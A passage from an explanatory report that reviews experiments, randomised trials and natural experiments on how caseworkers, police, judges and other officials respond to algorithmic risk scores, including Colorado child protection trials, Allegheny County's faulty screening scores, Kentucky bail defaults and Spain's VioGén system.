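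The Commission's experiment looks like the first situation. Professionals who had said beforehand that they preferred women or Italians chose more of them, but this preference affected their choices about as much with advice as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues wanted to know whether a fair model might help biased people discriminate more precisely, and they found no clear sign that it did. The judges differed, because the same assessment moved their decisions in opposite directions.

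Of the two failures, selective use is better supported by experiments with people who have relevant professional experience. The judges and the police officers both showed some form of it, and neither the police officers nor the Commission's professionals followed advice blindly. The evidence is still modest, and a replication in the largest sample of civil servants failed. There is stronger evidence that people struggle to tell good advice from bad, which is one reason Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that officials can provide the protection such policies promise.

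### What changes with real cases

The participants in these experiments had little at stake. The Commission's professionals earned an average of about four to six euros from their choices, and nobody would hold them responsible for a child's injury or a family's lost income. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier research that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance on a system, while having to answer to other people reduces automation bias. A child protection team with four referrals to settle in an hour is short of time and also has to answer for its decisions, so the experiments could understate or overstate how far it would follow a score.

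Officials may also be blamed more for wrongly ignoring a high score than for wrongly following one. A caseworker who mistakenly closes a report despite a high score has ignored a warning that is on file, while one who investigates a harmless family can cite the score as a reason. That would encourage officials to follow high scores more readily than low ones. Online experiments are poorly suited to detecting this effect because participants face no consequences for their decisions.

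Lay participants may also be a poor guide to how trained staff behave. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on a military task. Both groups could change their answers after seeing advice from an AI system or a human analyst. The public changed their answers more often in every condition. The cadets' training may explain the difference, although the study did not test this. If so, experiments on Mechanical Turk would tend to exaggerate how easily a score sways an official.

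Some researchers, including those who ran a child protection trial in Colorado, have moved on to live cases. Outside the four services, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with admissions officers at a selective US university on 19,545 real applications. Showing officers a score known to be worse would have been unethical, so the researchers built two models of similar accuracy and chose at random which one's score to display. The two models put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Even so, applicants whose officer saw the more favourable score were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted.

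That is much less influence than the experiments with judges and lay participants suggest. But both scores were defensible, so the study did not test whether the officers could spot a wrong one. The officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university never used the score as a threshold. The study by Lee and colleagues is therefore a better guide to a screening team that discusses a score along with the rest of the file than to a supervisor in Allegheny County who starts from a default decision.

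## Randomised trials inside agencies

A randomised trial inside an agency uses real cases and changes one thing, usually whether officials can see the score. Researchers randomly select which cases have a score available, so if the two groups later differ by more than chance would explain, access to the score caused the difference. Researchers usually count every case in which officials could have looked at the score, whether or not they did. The effect measured this way is called the *intention-to-treat effect*, and it suits agencies that offer staff a tool but can't make them use it.

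### A trial in Colorado

The trial with the most detailed results was in child protection. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children reported by phone to a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. They do not name the county, but Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies it as Larimer County.

Three or four teams of about five people met there each weekday morning. After someone read out the caller's account, a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the family in the tool. The screen showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child in treatment group households, with the highest score most prominent, and no score for control group households. A household stayed in the same group if somebody reported it again.

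Like the child protection models described earlier, this one predicted removal from home and did not use the current allegation. The screen also showed the chance of removal for each score, which was below 0.5 percent at a score of 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. The chance therefore rose more between 15 and 20 than between 1 and 15, but teams seem to have discussed only the score itself.

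Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require it, and nobody faced consequences for ignoring it. The meeting notes record a score in at least 73 percent of the cases where one was available. Teams discussed each case until everyone agreed on whether to investigate.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from the whole state. Removals and repeat reports would have been easier to obtain, but they depend partly on the agency and the people who call it. The researchers chose in advance six kinds of hospital visit that earlier research had linked to abuse or neglect. The p-value in the last column is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large.

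| Type of visit | Visits per 1,000 children, no score available | Difference with access to the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 543 | −69 | 0.112 |
| Injury | 166 | −34 | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 137 | −16 | 0.335 |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 79 | −34 | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −2 | 0.585 |

The main estimate is a 21 percent fall in injury admissions. Its standard error implies a wide 95 percent confidence interval, from about 43 percent fewer admissions to 2 percent more. A 2025 version of the paper estimated a 29 percent fall.

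Grimon and Mills also combined the six measures into one equally weighted index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower with access to the score (p = 0.046). They had registered the six measures before the trial, but not the index. A plain count of visits fell by 13 percent (p = 0.100). The difference was clearest among the most harmed children. Access cut the share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index from about 1.5 to 0.6 percent, or roughly 20 children, but this comparison was not registered either.

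Luck is a less likely explanation because all six differences point the same way. It is also less likely because the tool was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to open the scores of 11 percent of the children in the treatment group, and those children fared about as well as the control group. A benefit is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. The trial was too small to show whether access changed the number of removals.

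The results on inequality are weaker. Harm fell most among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls, but the gaps could have narrowed by chance. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills have since traced to a software command that mishandled their analysis.

They also found that, without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than to investigate other children with similar scores. When teams had the score, the rates were comparable. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, and some groups in this comparison included as few as 23 of them, so the 60-point figure may be far off even if the direction is right.

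### The developers' part in the research

Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built the tool. The centre also gave the researchers the scores and each household's treatment status, and the trial is part of a wider research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. A coding error by the implementing partner made the chance of treatment depend on the number of siblings for a small subset of children. Grimon and Mills corrected for this.

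According to the paper's affiliations, neither of its two authors is on the centre's staff. A Princeton University health centre paid for the project, and the main outcomes came from hospitals, which had no stake in the tool. These arrangements limit how much the developers could have influenced the result. But the choice of which outcomes to combine, and how, was still open after the trial began. The best check would be for an independent team to repeat the study.

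### The same number of investigations, but different children

Teams investigated about 30 percent of children whether or not they could see a score, but the score may still have changed which children they investigated. If teams investigated 300 of every 1,000 children in each group, the two rates alone are consistent with access to the score changing anywhere from 0 to 600 decisions per 1,000. At the maximum, teams with the score would close all 300 cases they would otherwise have investigated and investigate 300 others.

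Among children whose cases the teams closed, later harm, as measured from hospital records, was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score had been available. The agency did not investigate these children whether or not the team had the score, so the most likely explanation is that teams with the score were better at picking out the safe cases. When teams with the score did order an investigation, investigators recorded an injury for about 11 percent of children, compared with 6 percent in the control group, although the investigators were not given the score.

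Teams investigated children at nearly the same rate across the whole range of scores, whether or not they could see the scores. Grimon and Mills point out that 30 percent of children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another visit might have added little. Teams may have been considering whether a visit would help, which a prediction of removal does not measure.

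They attribute the improvement to the score freeing staff's attention. Staff could already look up almost everything in the model, but only by searching old records during a short meeting. With the family's history summarised on the screen, they could spend more of the discussion on what the caller had just reported and whether it marked a change.

The meeting notes offer some support for this. With access, teams were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "new" or "prior". Almost all of the reduction in harm was in complicated cases, including those with uncertainty recorded in the notes and those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss. Average discussion time did not change significantly.

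This evidence is indirect, because notes vary in quality and record only part of a conversation. Grimon and Mills acknowledge another possible explanation, that seeing any number at all reminded teams to think about the family's history. A trial of access compares decisions made with and without a score, so it cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot measure influence in the strict sense, which requires varying the number itself, as Lee and colleagues did with university applicants.

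### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

If access to the score helped even though teams did not follow it, following it might have helped more. The researchers could not test this directly because state law forbids teams from simply following the score. For example, a team must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. It must not investigate a family with a long history if the new report does not describe abuse or neglect.

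Grimon and Mills instead estimated the results of an imaginary rule that ranks the control group by score and investigates the top 30 percent. They sorted the children into four groups:

- Where the team and the rule would both investigate, the child's actual outcome stands.
- Where both would close the case, the actual outcome also stands.
- Where the team investigated but the rule would not, they assumed the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This assumption favours the algorithm.
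- Where the team closed the case but the rule would investigate, they subtracted an assumed benefit of investigation from the harm that the child went on to suffer.

For a child in the last group, the estimated harm is:

max(*y* − *R*, *h*)

Here *y* is the harm recorded after the team closed the case, *R* is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and *h* is the lowest possible value of the index, for a child with no relevant hospital visits. Nobody knows *R*, so the researchers repeated the calculation for a range of values. Teams with the score did better than the algorithm alone for any benefit below one standard deviation. That is already twice the difference in harm between children in foster care and other children.

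The difference was not statistically significant, however. The paper's abstract still states that the combination "would outperform algorithmic automation". That is a reasonable reading, because the comparison is set up in the algorithm's favour, but it is not an established result. It also concerns only one model, which had no access to the allegation. A model that used the caller's account might do better alone, and would leave staff with less to add.

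The researchers also asked whether a compulsory investigation at the highest scores, similar to Allegheny County's default, would have caught children whom the teams missed. Among children with a score of 20 whose cases the teams closed, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the teams could not see the score, and about 0.1 above when they could. A mandate might therefore have helped a county whose staff could not see the score, but would have added much less once they could. The estimate rests on a small group, and the reduction has a p-value of 0.070.

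An algorithm acting alone would also have investigated Hispanic and low-income children significantly more often than teams without the score did. Grimon and Mills found no sign that, with these extra investigations, the algorithm would have prevented more harm to these children than teams with the score did.

### Two other counties

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran a similar trial in Douglas County, also in Colorado, and published it in the *Journal of Human Resources* in 2025. The county had developed its tool with the same New Zealand centre, and teams again saw a score from 1 to 20. The three researchers had no part in building the tool, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026), a companion study based on transcripts of the meetings.

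The effects were modest. According to Allegheny County's review of the research, which draws on a 2023 version of the study, the tool cut the time spent on each referral by about 5 percent, and staff relied on it less when they had better information. Grimon and Mills add that investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial was too small to detect effects on what later happened to the children.

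Part of the reason is that the Douglas County trial randomly assigned the tool to teams rather than to families, so a family could come before a team without it one month and a team with it the next. If half the teams have access, a family first seen without the score and then reported twice more has a 75 percent chance of at least one scored discussion. The two groups of families therefore become more alike over time, which makes any effect on later harm harder to detect. The pandemic also disrupted the trial.

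Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three of the Douglas County trial's authors, suggest that caseworkers limited the effect by discounting scores that were middling or at odds with their own view. Staff in Larimer did not follow the score either, so both trials indicate that teams with full discretion do not simply defer to it. The trials do not really disagree about harm, because only Larimer's was able to measure it well. The benefit there showed up only in hospital records, which the Douglas County trial had too little data to match. In another county, where the score was available only in morning sessions, Haim and Vaithianathan also found small effects on decisions, which faded over time.

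*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Access to a risk score led to more foster placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened.

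Here, officials did move toward the score. The effect on children's safety is harder to judge than in Larimer County, because a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that prompted the earlier reports. If showing staff a high score makes removal more likely, it will also make a model trained to predict removal look more accurate in later records.

### Patrol officers and the map

In policing, researchers have randomised the maps that show officers where to patrol. An official in a child protection meeting can ignore the score only by disagreeing with it or not opening it, but a patrol officer can also fail to reach the mapped area because of an emergency call at the other end of the district.

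Priscillia Hunt, Jessica Saunders and John Hollywood of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, evaluated a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2014. Three police districts received forecasts of property crime for small blocks of the city, while three control districts kept using conventional crime maps. Over seven months, the forecasts produced no statistically significant reduction in property crime. But the police had not carried out the plan in full. Commanders did not hold the planned monthly meetings to agree on how to respond to the forecasts, and tactics and effort varied between commands. The evaluators therefore could not tell whether the approach was ineffective or the department had not properly tried it.

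In 2015, George Mohler and colleagues reported more favourable results from tests of the earthquake-style model in Los Angeles and Kent. In Los Angeles, officers were given a patrol map each day from either the algorithm or a crime analyst, chosen at random. They were asked to visit the marked boxes when they had time. At average levels of patrol, the algorithm's maps were associated with 7.4 percent less crime, while the analysts' maps had no statistically significant effect. In Kent, the researchers compared only the accuracy of the forecasts. Across the two places, the algorithm correctly predicted between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did.

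The 7.4 percent figure is less reliable than it appears. The trial randomised who drew the map, but not how long officers spent in the boxes, which depended on the officers and their workload. Officers have more free time on quiet days, so patrols can look effective when crime was low anyway. Finding a significant effect for one kind of map but not the other also does not prove that the two kinds differed. Several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol.

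In Philadelphia, Jerry Ratcliffe and colleagues tested how much freedom to give officers. For their 2021 paper, they randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. The first group carried on as usual. In the second, officers learned at the start of a shift which areas the HunchLab software had picked and could act on this as they saw fit. The third group sent a dedicated marked car to those areas, and the fourth sent a dedicated unmarked car.

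Neither telling officers about the forecast nor using unmarked cars had a detectable effect on crime. Areas with marked cars had 31 percent less property crime than expected, but this could have been chance because so few crimes happen in such small areas. None of the arrangements reduced violent crime.

The trials in Shreveport and Philadelphia both show how discretion can hide the value of a forecast, or the lack of it. If officers follow the map on only some shifts, then roughly:

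measured effect = share of shifts on which officers follow the map × effect when they do

Suppose patrols cut crime in a marked area by 10 percent, but officers go there on only 40 percent of shifts. The measured effect is then 4 percent, and researchers need about six times as much data to detect it as they would if officers went on every shift. A finding of "no effect" may therefore be due more to the officers' behaviour than to the software.

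Failure to follow the map is also poor evidence that an officer used her judgement. She may have skipped a marked area because she knew that the burglar who worked there was in custody, which is information the software lacks. Or she may have spent the shift answering calls and made no decision about the forecast. The patrol log may look the same in both cases.

### Courts and job centres

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, came closer to the setting of an official who decides alone. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) studied one judge's decisions about whether to release people after arrest and on what conditions. The judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used risk score, in randomly selected cases. In the early data, the score made little overall difference to the decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women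 and stricter for high-risk men, effects that would partly cancel out in the average. Because the trial involved only one judge, it provides little evidence of how others would respond.

Caseworkers in Swiss employment offices showed even less interest in the advice they received. Stefanie Behncke, Markus Frölich and Michael Lechner (2009) reported a trial that randomly chose half of the caseworkers in the pilot offices to receive a prediction of how each available programme would affect a jobseeker's chances of work. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues recommend this kind of prediction. The caseworkers kept full discretion and largely ignored the predictions.

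### Would the results hold elsewhere?

The Larimer trial took place under favourable conditions. The developers designed the tool around needs that staff had described. Workers were trained, with examples, on why they should not decide on the score alone, and they knew which facts the model used and which only they had. They also made decisions as a group. Grimon and Mills think these features may explain much of the success, and they report signs that larger teams used the score more fairly, although team size was not randomised.

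The county was also unusual in that household income was about 15 percent above the national average, 92 percent of the population was white, and teams investigated 30 percent of referrals, compared with about half nationally. Agencies that agree to a trial probably also have managers who are willing to find out that their tool doesn't work. The results are least likely to carry over to an agency that buys a score to save staff time, doesn't tell the people who use it how it works, and asks them to explain every decision that departs from it.

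Visa triage has several of these features, and a trial of it would need a different design. The Home Office's routing tool affects both what an officer knows about an application and how much scrutiny it gets, so a higher refusal rate among "complex" applications could come from the label, the extra checks or real differences between applicants. Researchers could isolate the label's effect by hiding it from officers in a random sample of cases while keeping the checks the same. To measure the effect of the checks, they would also have to give some "non-complex" applications the full set.

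A fraud unit could do much the same by adding randomly chosen claims to its investigators' lists and hiding which claims the model had flagged. If investigators found fraud in flagged claims less often when the flag was hidden than when it was shown, the flag would be influencing their findings.

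## Natural experiments in case records

To run a trial, researchers need an agency that will hide scores from some of its staff. Where no agency has agreed to that, an accident or a change of policy may have a similar effect. For example, a computer might show the score in some meetings but not others, or display wrong numbers for a while, or a new law might make judges consult a score they used to ignore. Researchers can then compare the decisions in the case records. They call this a *natural experiment*.

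Researchers did not assign the scores at random, so they have to argue that whatever determined which officials saw which score was unrelated to the cases. A common safeguard is *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change over time among officials who gained access to a score and subtracts the change among officials who did not. This removes any constant difference between the two groups, provided that both would have changed by the same amount without the score.

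### A score that worked only in the morning

Haim and Vaithianathan found such an accident in the western US county described earlier. The county gave its screening teams a risk score in December 2021, but teams could open it in morning meetings and not in afternoon ones because of a limit in the case management system. The records run from October 2020 to September 2023 and contain about 130,000 observations. The main estimates use only about 22,800 of them, because the researchers often could not tell which supervisor had led the meeting.

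In the simplest comparison, teams screened in 43.7 percent of children when the score was available and 47.3 percent when it was not. The table below shows the change in percentage points for each risk band. The figures come from adding up the coefficients in the researchers' fullest model, which controls for the supervisor, the date and the features of the case.

| Risk band | Screened in | Informal assessment | Formal investigation |
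|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −4.9 | +1.2 |
| Low | −4.0 | −6.5 | +2.5 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −2.6 | +7.1 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.6 | +3.0 |

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score reduced screening in for low-risk referrals, had no effect on high-risk ones, and moved cases towards the less intrusive track. The estimates support the first conclusion only weakly, because chance could explain the fall in the very low band. They do not fit the other two well. Formal investigations rose by about seven points in the high band, which differed significantly from the change in the very low band, and informal assessments fell in every band.

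The researchers also compared referrals where the facilitator had opened the score with those where they had not. When the facilitator had opened it, the screen-in rate was about nine percentage points lower in the low and medium bands, and two to four points lower in the others. This result is closer to the researchers' summary. However, facilitators chose when to look, so the two groups of referrals may have differed in other ways.

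A more basic problem is that the county's timestamps did not reliably separate morning from afternoon meetings before the launch. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was the same. Even if afternoon teams had always screened in 37 percent, the score could have lowered the morning rate from 52 percent or raised it from 44. Haim and Vaithianathan call their design difference-in-differences in the abstract, but they acknowledge in their limitations that the timestamps ruled out such a design. They adjusted for supervisors and dates instead, which makes this much weaker evidence than the randomised trial by Grimon and Mills.

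Haim and Vaithianathan also report that the effects were concentrated in the early months and then faded, though no table in the paper shows the decline. Facilitators were opening the score more often by then, so the effects didn't fade because staff ignored the dashboard. Staff may have looked at the score but stopped giving it weight. Or they may have learned which families tend to score high and used that knowledge in the afternoon too, which would shrink the difference between the sessions even if the score still mattered. Haim and Vaithianathan think staff saw too few scores to learn this much, and add that the model may also have become less accurate.

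The dashboard's colours allowed another test. The model produces a continuous probability, but the colour changes at fixed points, so a sudden jump in decisions at one of those points could be an effect of the colour. Haim and Vaithianathan found no jump at most of them. But teams screened in more referrals and ordered more formal investigations where orange turned to red, although the county had attached no recommendation to any colour.

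Comparing families just above and just below a cut-off assumes that the two groups are alike. In the 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Riccardo Fogliato, Maria De-Arteaga and Alexandra Chouldechova rejected this method for Allegheny County's tool because the tool's inputs are not continuous. A small difference in score can therefore come from an important difference between two families.

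Vaithianathan develops such tools, including Colorado's, so she has an interest in how they perform. Readers can learn this only from her affiliation and the paper's reference list. The small, fading effect does little to promote the tool, but the summary is still more favourable to it than the tables are.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

From August 2016 until February 2019, a fault caused Allegheny County's screening tool to treat some facts about families as zero when they were not. As a result, the tool often displayed a score that was too low, and occasionally one that was too high. The errors were mostly small, and screeners did not know about them.

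The tool was then in its first version. One model predicted placement in foster care and another predicted a further report, and the screener saw the higher of the two scores. A placement score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" flag, which only a supervisor could override.

For the 2020 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores from corrected data and could then compare them with the scores screeners had seen. A "correct" score here is the one the tool would have produced without the fault, and it could still be a poor guide to the danger a child was in.

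Staff overrode 34 percent of all flags by not investigating the case, and 43 percent of the flags that were wrong. The difference was clearer for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in for investigation almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. More than half of the underestimated cases that were investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15 percent of the others.

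This is good evidence that staff did not simply copy the score, but weaker evidence that they noticed mistakes. The fault did not affect families at random. A family whose record contained facts that the tool had wrongly set to zero was probably in more trouble than another family with the same displayed score. A screener who paid attention to the caller and the file would therefore investigate the first family more often, even without suspecting that the score was wrong.

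The 2022 version uses regressions that control for the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener. It confirms that when a score was too low, staff did not tend to close the case on that basis. But cases with a mistaken flag, and the inflated score behind it, had about two and a half times the odds of being investigated compared with similar cases without a flag (p = 0.02). These investigations were also less likely to lead to services, which may be a sign of automation bias.

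The results are compatible. Staff were more suspicious of wrong flags than of correct ones, but a wrong flag may still have led them to investigate families they would otherwise have left alone. However, the later dataset has only 41 such referrals. If the earlier figure of 57 percent comes from a similar number of referrals, its margin of error is about 15 points either way, a range that easily includes 66 percent.

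The tool changed decisions. Among referrals with a correct placement score of 18 or more, staff investigated 65 percent before the launch and 77 percent afterwards. For all other referrals, the share fell from 61 to 49 percent. Fogliato and colleagues found no similar shift between 2015 and early 2016, before the tool existed. But they had no comparison county. They also cannot separate the effect of the information from that of having to ask a supervisor, because the score and the flag were introduced together.

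### Newer and more experienced screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that staff could make up for wrong scores because they still had the original records and many had learned the job without a score. If so, the safeguard might weaken as those people left. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, looked for signs of such weakening in 28,736 Allegheny referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. They compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked there before the tool was introduced, with 16 who started later and 49 temporary workers.

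For otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by 0.8 percentage points when a senior screener decided and by 1.1 percentage points when a newer permanent staff member did. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for senior staff and 21 for newer staff. Senior screeners investigated more often than newer ones at every score, and the difference was largest at low scores.

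Temporary workers' decisions followed the score no more closely than those of senior staff, which does not fit the obvious explanation that people who learned the job with a score rely on it more. Newer staff were also no worse at dealing with the fault. When the displayed score was too low, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate than when it was correct. The feared loss of skill had therefore not appeared by mid-2018, when the data on wrong scores end.

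These figures measure how often screeners agreed with the score, not how much it influenced them. A screener who read the files carefully would investigate high-scoring families more often even without looking at the score. The figures also don't show who decided better, because Cheng and Chouldechova had no reliable record of which children came to harm.

### Racial gaps with and without the staff

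Staff can reduce the disparities a score would produce, or introduce new ones. Fogliato and colleagues compared the shares of referrals that led to an investigation before and after the county introduced the tool. They also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the referrals with the highest scores, keeping the number of investigations the same.

| | At least one Black child | Other referrals | Gap |
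|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Score alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Hao-Fei Cheng and co-authors (2022) reported a similar result from four years of Allegheny decisions. The score alone would have produced a gap of 20 points between Black and white children, while staff using it produced a gap of 9. In interviews, staff attributed the difference to looking at the whole case. County officials told the Associated Press that such comparisons were hypothetical because staff can always override the tool. They are hypothetical, but comparing staff decisions with the score alone shows what staff contribute.

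A smaller gap does not prove that staff corrected a bias. If they had followed the score in 60 percent of cases and chosen at random whether to investigate the rest, at the same rate for every group, the gap would still have fallen from 15 points to 9. The evidence on underestimated scores suggests that Allegheny's staff did better than random choice. But Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that staff followed the score differently for Black children, and they attribute the smaller gap to the other information that staff used.

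They did find that staff were more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children at any given score, with odds about 50 percent higher. Cheng and Chouldechova also found a gap at equal scores. It was 5.5 percentage points after the county had repaired the fault, but shrank to 0.7 points once they adjusted for a longer list of case features, including the number and ages of the children, the specific allegations among 237 categories, and whether the caller was legally required to report. If callers report Black families for different things, this adjustment removes the effect of those differences from the gap. Whether it should depends on whether the reports reflect real differences in danger or the callers' prejudices, and that cannot be determined from the records.

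Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan reached a more favourable conclusion in a 2023 manuscript. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary of the manuscript, the tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in screening decisions, case openings and removals from home. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan led the team that developed the tool.

The findings on case openings and removals can be consistent with the constant nine-point gap in screening rates, because those decisions come after screening. If the tool changed which Black and white children staff investigated, removal rates could become more equal while the gap in screening rates stayed the same. The studies do disagree about screening itself.

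Part of the reason may be that researchers count different cases. After the tool's launch, the overall screening-in rate was about 45 percent in the 2020 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 57 percent in the 2022 version and 42 percent in Cheng and Chouldechova's data. The fault also matters because it inflated scores for white children more often than for Black children, so screeners saw smaller racial differences than the model was meant to produce. The nine-point gap was measured while the fault was present, so a study that includes later years partly covers a different set of displayed scores.

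The gap between poor and other neighbourhoods also narrowed. Before the tool, staff investigated 66 percent of referrals involving children from poor neighbourhoods and 61 percent of others. Afterwards, they investigated 58 and 57 percent, while following the score alone would have meant investigating 65 and 54 percent. After allowing for other factors, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear effect of the tool on this gap.

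### A comparison across 121 counties

All these results come from two counties that use scores to screen reports. Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, studied tools that caseworkers use at the next stage, the investigation. He analysed just over a million investigations in 121 counties across eight states that adopted such tools between 2016 and 2019.

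The most widely used tool estimates the chance that an agency will confirm maltreatment of the same child again within twelve months, and flags children for whom that chance is above 50 percent. Before the agency decides whether to confirm the allegation, a flag commonly leads the caseworker to review the evidence in depth and a supervisor to review the file separately. Any effect of a flag therefore reflects both the score and the extra review.

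Eiermann matched child protection investigations conducted after a county adopted a risk-scoring tool with similar ones from the same county before it did. Confirmations of maltreatment fell by only about 1 percent overall. They fell among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children, did not change significantly among white children, and rose among high-risk children, many of whose families depended on public assistance. Children were no less likely to have maltreatment confirmed again within a year, though the tools were meant partly to prevent this.

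The effects also varied in size between counties. Eiermann lists several ways a score might change nothing, such as caseworkers citing it only when it supports a decision they have already made. His data show the outcomes of investigations but not how anyone used the score, so he could not check how often this happened.

Eiermann compared each county only with its own past, so any other change at the time of adoption could affect the result. He allowed for trends in funding, poverty and caseload, and looked for a jump around the adoption date as a check. More than 300 counties had access to such tools, but the data don't identify counties with few reports, and the results may not hold in the rural counties he had to leave out.

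### Names without instructions in Chicago

Child protection officials receive a high score when they have a decision to make, but Chicago's police received a list of people and had to work out what to use it for. In 2013 the department tried out the first version of this list, called the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people rated most likely to be involved in a shooting.

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, the RAND researchers who evaluated the Shreveport trial, also evaluated this pilot in 2016. Officers had received little practical direction about what to do with the names, and senior managers paid the project little attention. The researchers found no effect on the city's homicide trend. Compared with others who had similar records, people on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed, but they were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting.

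Saunders and colleagues suggested that some officers had used the list to find suspects after a shooting. The people on the list may also have been more dangerous than the comparison group in ways the records did not capture, but then one might expect them to be shot more often too, since shooters and victims are often the same people. The police department replied that it had since improved both the list and its use, so the result applies to the early version. It is still a reason not to measure influence only by the outcome an agency intended, because the list did nothing by that measure but may have changed who was arrested.

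### Judges in Kentucky

Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies whose staff ignore a score could make its recommendation the default and ask staff to explain any override. Kentucky tried something similar with bail, the decision on whether a defendant can go home before trial and on what terms. A 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score. For defendants at low or moderate risk, the default became release without payment, and judges had to give a reason for any other decision.

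Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases for a 2018 article. Judges at first changed the release terms they set considerably, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. Judges then gradually returned to many of their old habits. The law had stayed the same, so requiring judges to give a reason for departing from the default was not enough to keep them following it. More defendants missed court or committed new offences during the period of greater release.

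The drift resembles the fading that Haim and Vaithianathan report, except that Kentucky's judges were departing from a formal recommendation. They were not necessarily wrong to do so. An official may return to an old habit because it is comfortable, or because the new rule is producing bad results.

Alex Albright found in 2019 that judges in Kentucky counties with a larger white population followed the state's default recommendation more often, so white defendants were more likely to come before a judge who accepted it. Judges also overrode the default more often for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants. Both patterns widened the racial gap in bail decisions, even though the policy recommended the same treatment for both groups.

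Stevenson, by contrast, found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different trends across the state's regions. That adjustment removes much of the difference between counties, one of the two patterns Albright describes. Albright also measured overrides, while Stevenson measured detention. An override affects the terms of bail, but detention also depends on whether the defendant can pay, so a racial gap in overrides need not produce an equal gap in detention.

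## Counts of how often officials depart from the recommendation

Albright could measure overrides in Kentucky because the courts had kept both the recommendation and the judge's decision. An agency that stores both can calculate how often they agree without an experiment or a comparison group, but this rate is hard to interpret. In Spain, the developers of a police risk score mention 95 percent agreement while explaining that officers can correct the software, and critics cite the same figure as evidence that officers leave the decision to the software.

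### Spain's VioGén scores

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007. When a woman reports her current or former partner for violence, the software estimates the risk that he will attack her again. A police officer fills in a form about the violence, the couple and their circumstances, and the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level. Each level comes with protection measures. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020), officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time at the lowest levels and may guard her house at the highest. By January 2025, police had made more than 7.1 million assessments.

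At the end of each assessment, the officer sees a summary of the answers and has to say whether the risk level is right. An officer who disagrees chooses another level and gives reasons. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by the ministry, reports that officers agree with the level about 95 percent of the time.

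The book takes the figure from a 2014 thesis by Jorge Zurita Bayona, as does *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. Officials also gave The New York Times a figure of about 95 percent for *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). If they relied on the thesis, their figure was ten years old and described a form that the ministry had since replaced.

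Eticas had no access to the system's data, and ministry sources told elDiario.es, a Spanish news site, that the audit lacked rigour because it relied on only 31 interviews. That objection does not affect the 95 percent figure, which the ministry's own book also uses. However, the audit at one point gives the figure as 95 percent of officers instead of 95 percent of cases, and concludes that officers are "delegating their agency onto the system". The same figure could arise if every officer changed one level in 20, or if one officer in 20 changed every level and the rest changed none.

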